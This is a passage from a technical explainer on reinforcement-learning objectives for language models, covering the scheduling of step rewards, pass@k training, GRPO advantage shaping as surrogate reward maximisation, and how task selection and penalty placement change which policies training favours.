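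Another option is to use step rewards only early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent learned from both step rewards and a reward for the final result. When the step rewards had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the result fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. On three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 of an agent trained on results alone. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the agent trained on results alone. Fading out step rewards, like fading out advice on an agent's choice of actions, means that training ends with only the original objective.

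### Training for one success in several attempts

Users often ask a model for several solutions and keep one that works. Developers measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

Suppose one model solves each of two problems 50% of the time, and another solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Both average 50% on single attempts. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of four independent attempts succeeds, the first model averages 94%. The second model almost always solves the first problem but solves the second only 34% of the time, for an average of 67%.

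Training for pass@k changes the objective. On any one problem, a higher chance of success per attempt (ρ) always means a higher pass@k, so the ranking of models changes only when one model does better on some problems and worse on others. A model that solved every problem every time would still be the best policy.

No reward for single responses has the same effect as pass@k. A checker gives only 0 or 1, so any function that keeps success better than failure only shifts and rescales those two values. Pass@k applies a function to the success rate on each problem, after averaging over attempts, so for each problem it has the form U(E[G]) rather than E[U(G)]. A designer can still write it as a reward by treating k attempts as a single action that earns 1 if any of them succeeds.

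### When adjusting advantages changes the objective

Some methods for improving pass@k derive the update from the objective, while others start from GRPO and adjust the advantages it gives to responses. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng prove in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) that the two approaches can be the same operation.

Let F be any smooth function of the success rate ρ on a problem. By the chain rule,

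∇F(ρ) = F′(ρ) ∇ρ.

The ordinary update, which raises average success, follows ∇ρ. A designer who wants to raise F(ρ) instead can multiply the ordinary advantages by F′(ρ). Conversely, a designer who multiplies them by some function of ρ is maximising the integral of that function, even if they had no objective in mind.

| Method | Multiplier at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.9 | What it maximises for each problem |
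|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ |
| GRPO | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 arcsin √ρ |
| GRPO, multiplied by 1 − ρ | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) |
| Pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 1 − (1 − ρ)⁴ |

Training for pass@4 provides almost no signal on a problem the model already solves 90% of the time. A 2025 pass@k method therefore mixes in ordinary GRPO advantages to keep some signal on easier problems.

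GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here √(ρ(1 − ρ)), which changes the objective so that it no longer maximises average success. For example, if two models each average 0.8 over two problems, the one with success rates of 0.8 and 0.8 scores 2.21 under GRPO's objective, and the one with rates of 1 and 0.6 scores 2.46, so GRPO favours the uneven model. At low success rates it favours the even one, because rates of 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.93, while rates of 0.4 and 0 score 0.68.

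Choosing training problems can have the same effect. The developers of the language model Kimi 1.5 showed it each problem with a frequency proportional to 1 − ρ, so it practised more on problems it usually failed. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that this matches the third row of the table. Bahrpeyma's scheme would class task selection as guidance outside the reward, but here it changes how training ranks policies.

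An adjustment can even change which policy is best. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding λ times the entropy of success and failure to GRPO's objective. This entropy is highest when the success rate, ρ, is 0.5. For λ above about 1.5, the objective peaks at a success rate below 1, so a model that always succeeds is no longer the best. They suggest that stopping short of a perfect success rate might help a model on new problems by preserving different approaches, but they do not formalise the idea.

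The equivalence is exact only with a very large number of responses per problem. Developers usually sample only a handful, so their estimates of ρ are noisy. The equivalence also assumes one update per batch of responses and no KL penalty.

The proof also does not cover methods that give different steps of one response different advantages. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) has a general-purpose model judge each step and adds the judgement to the advantage instead of the reward. *C3* (2026), which is unrelated to Bahrpeyma's class C3, sets up a comparison of three places to apply a penalty for unwanted behaviour: the final reward, the reward for the turn where the behaviour occurs, and the advantage after the program has calculated it. If the penalty is the same size and there is no discounting, each run has the same total reward under the first two, so they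 rank policies identically and differ only in how quickly the model learns which turn was at fault. A correction to the advantage is not part of that total. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open what objective, if any, adjustments to individual steps maximise.
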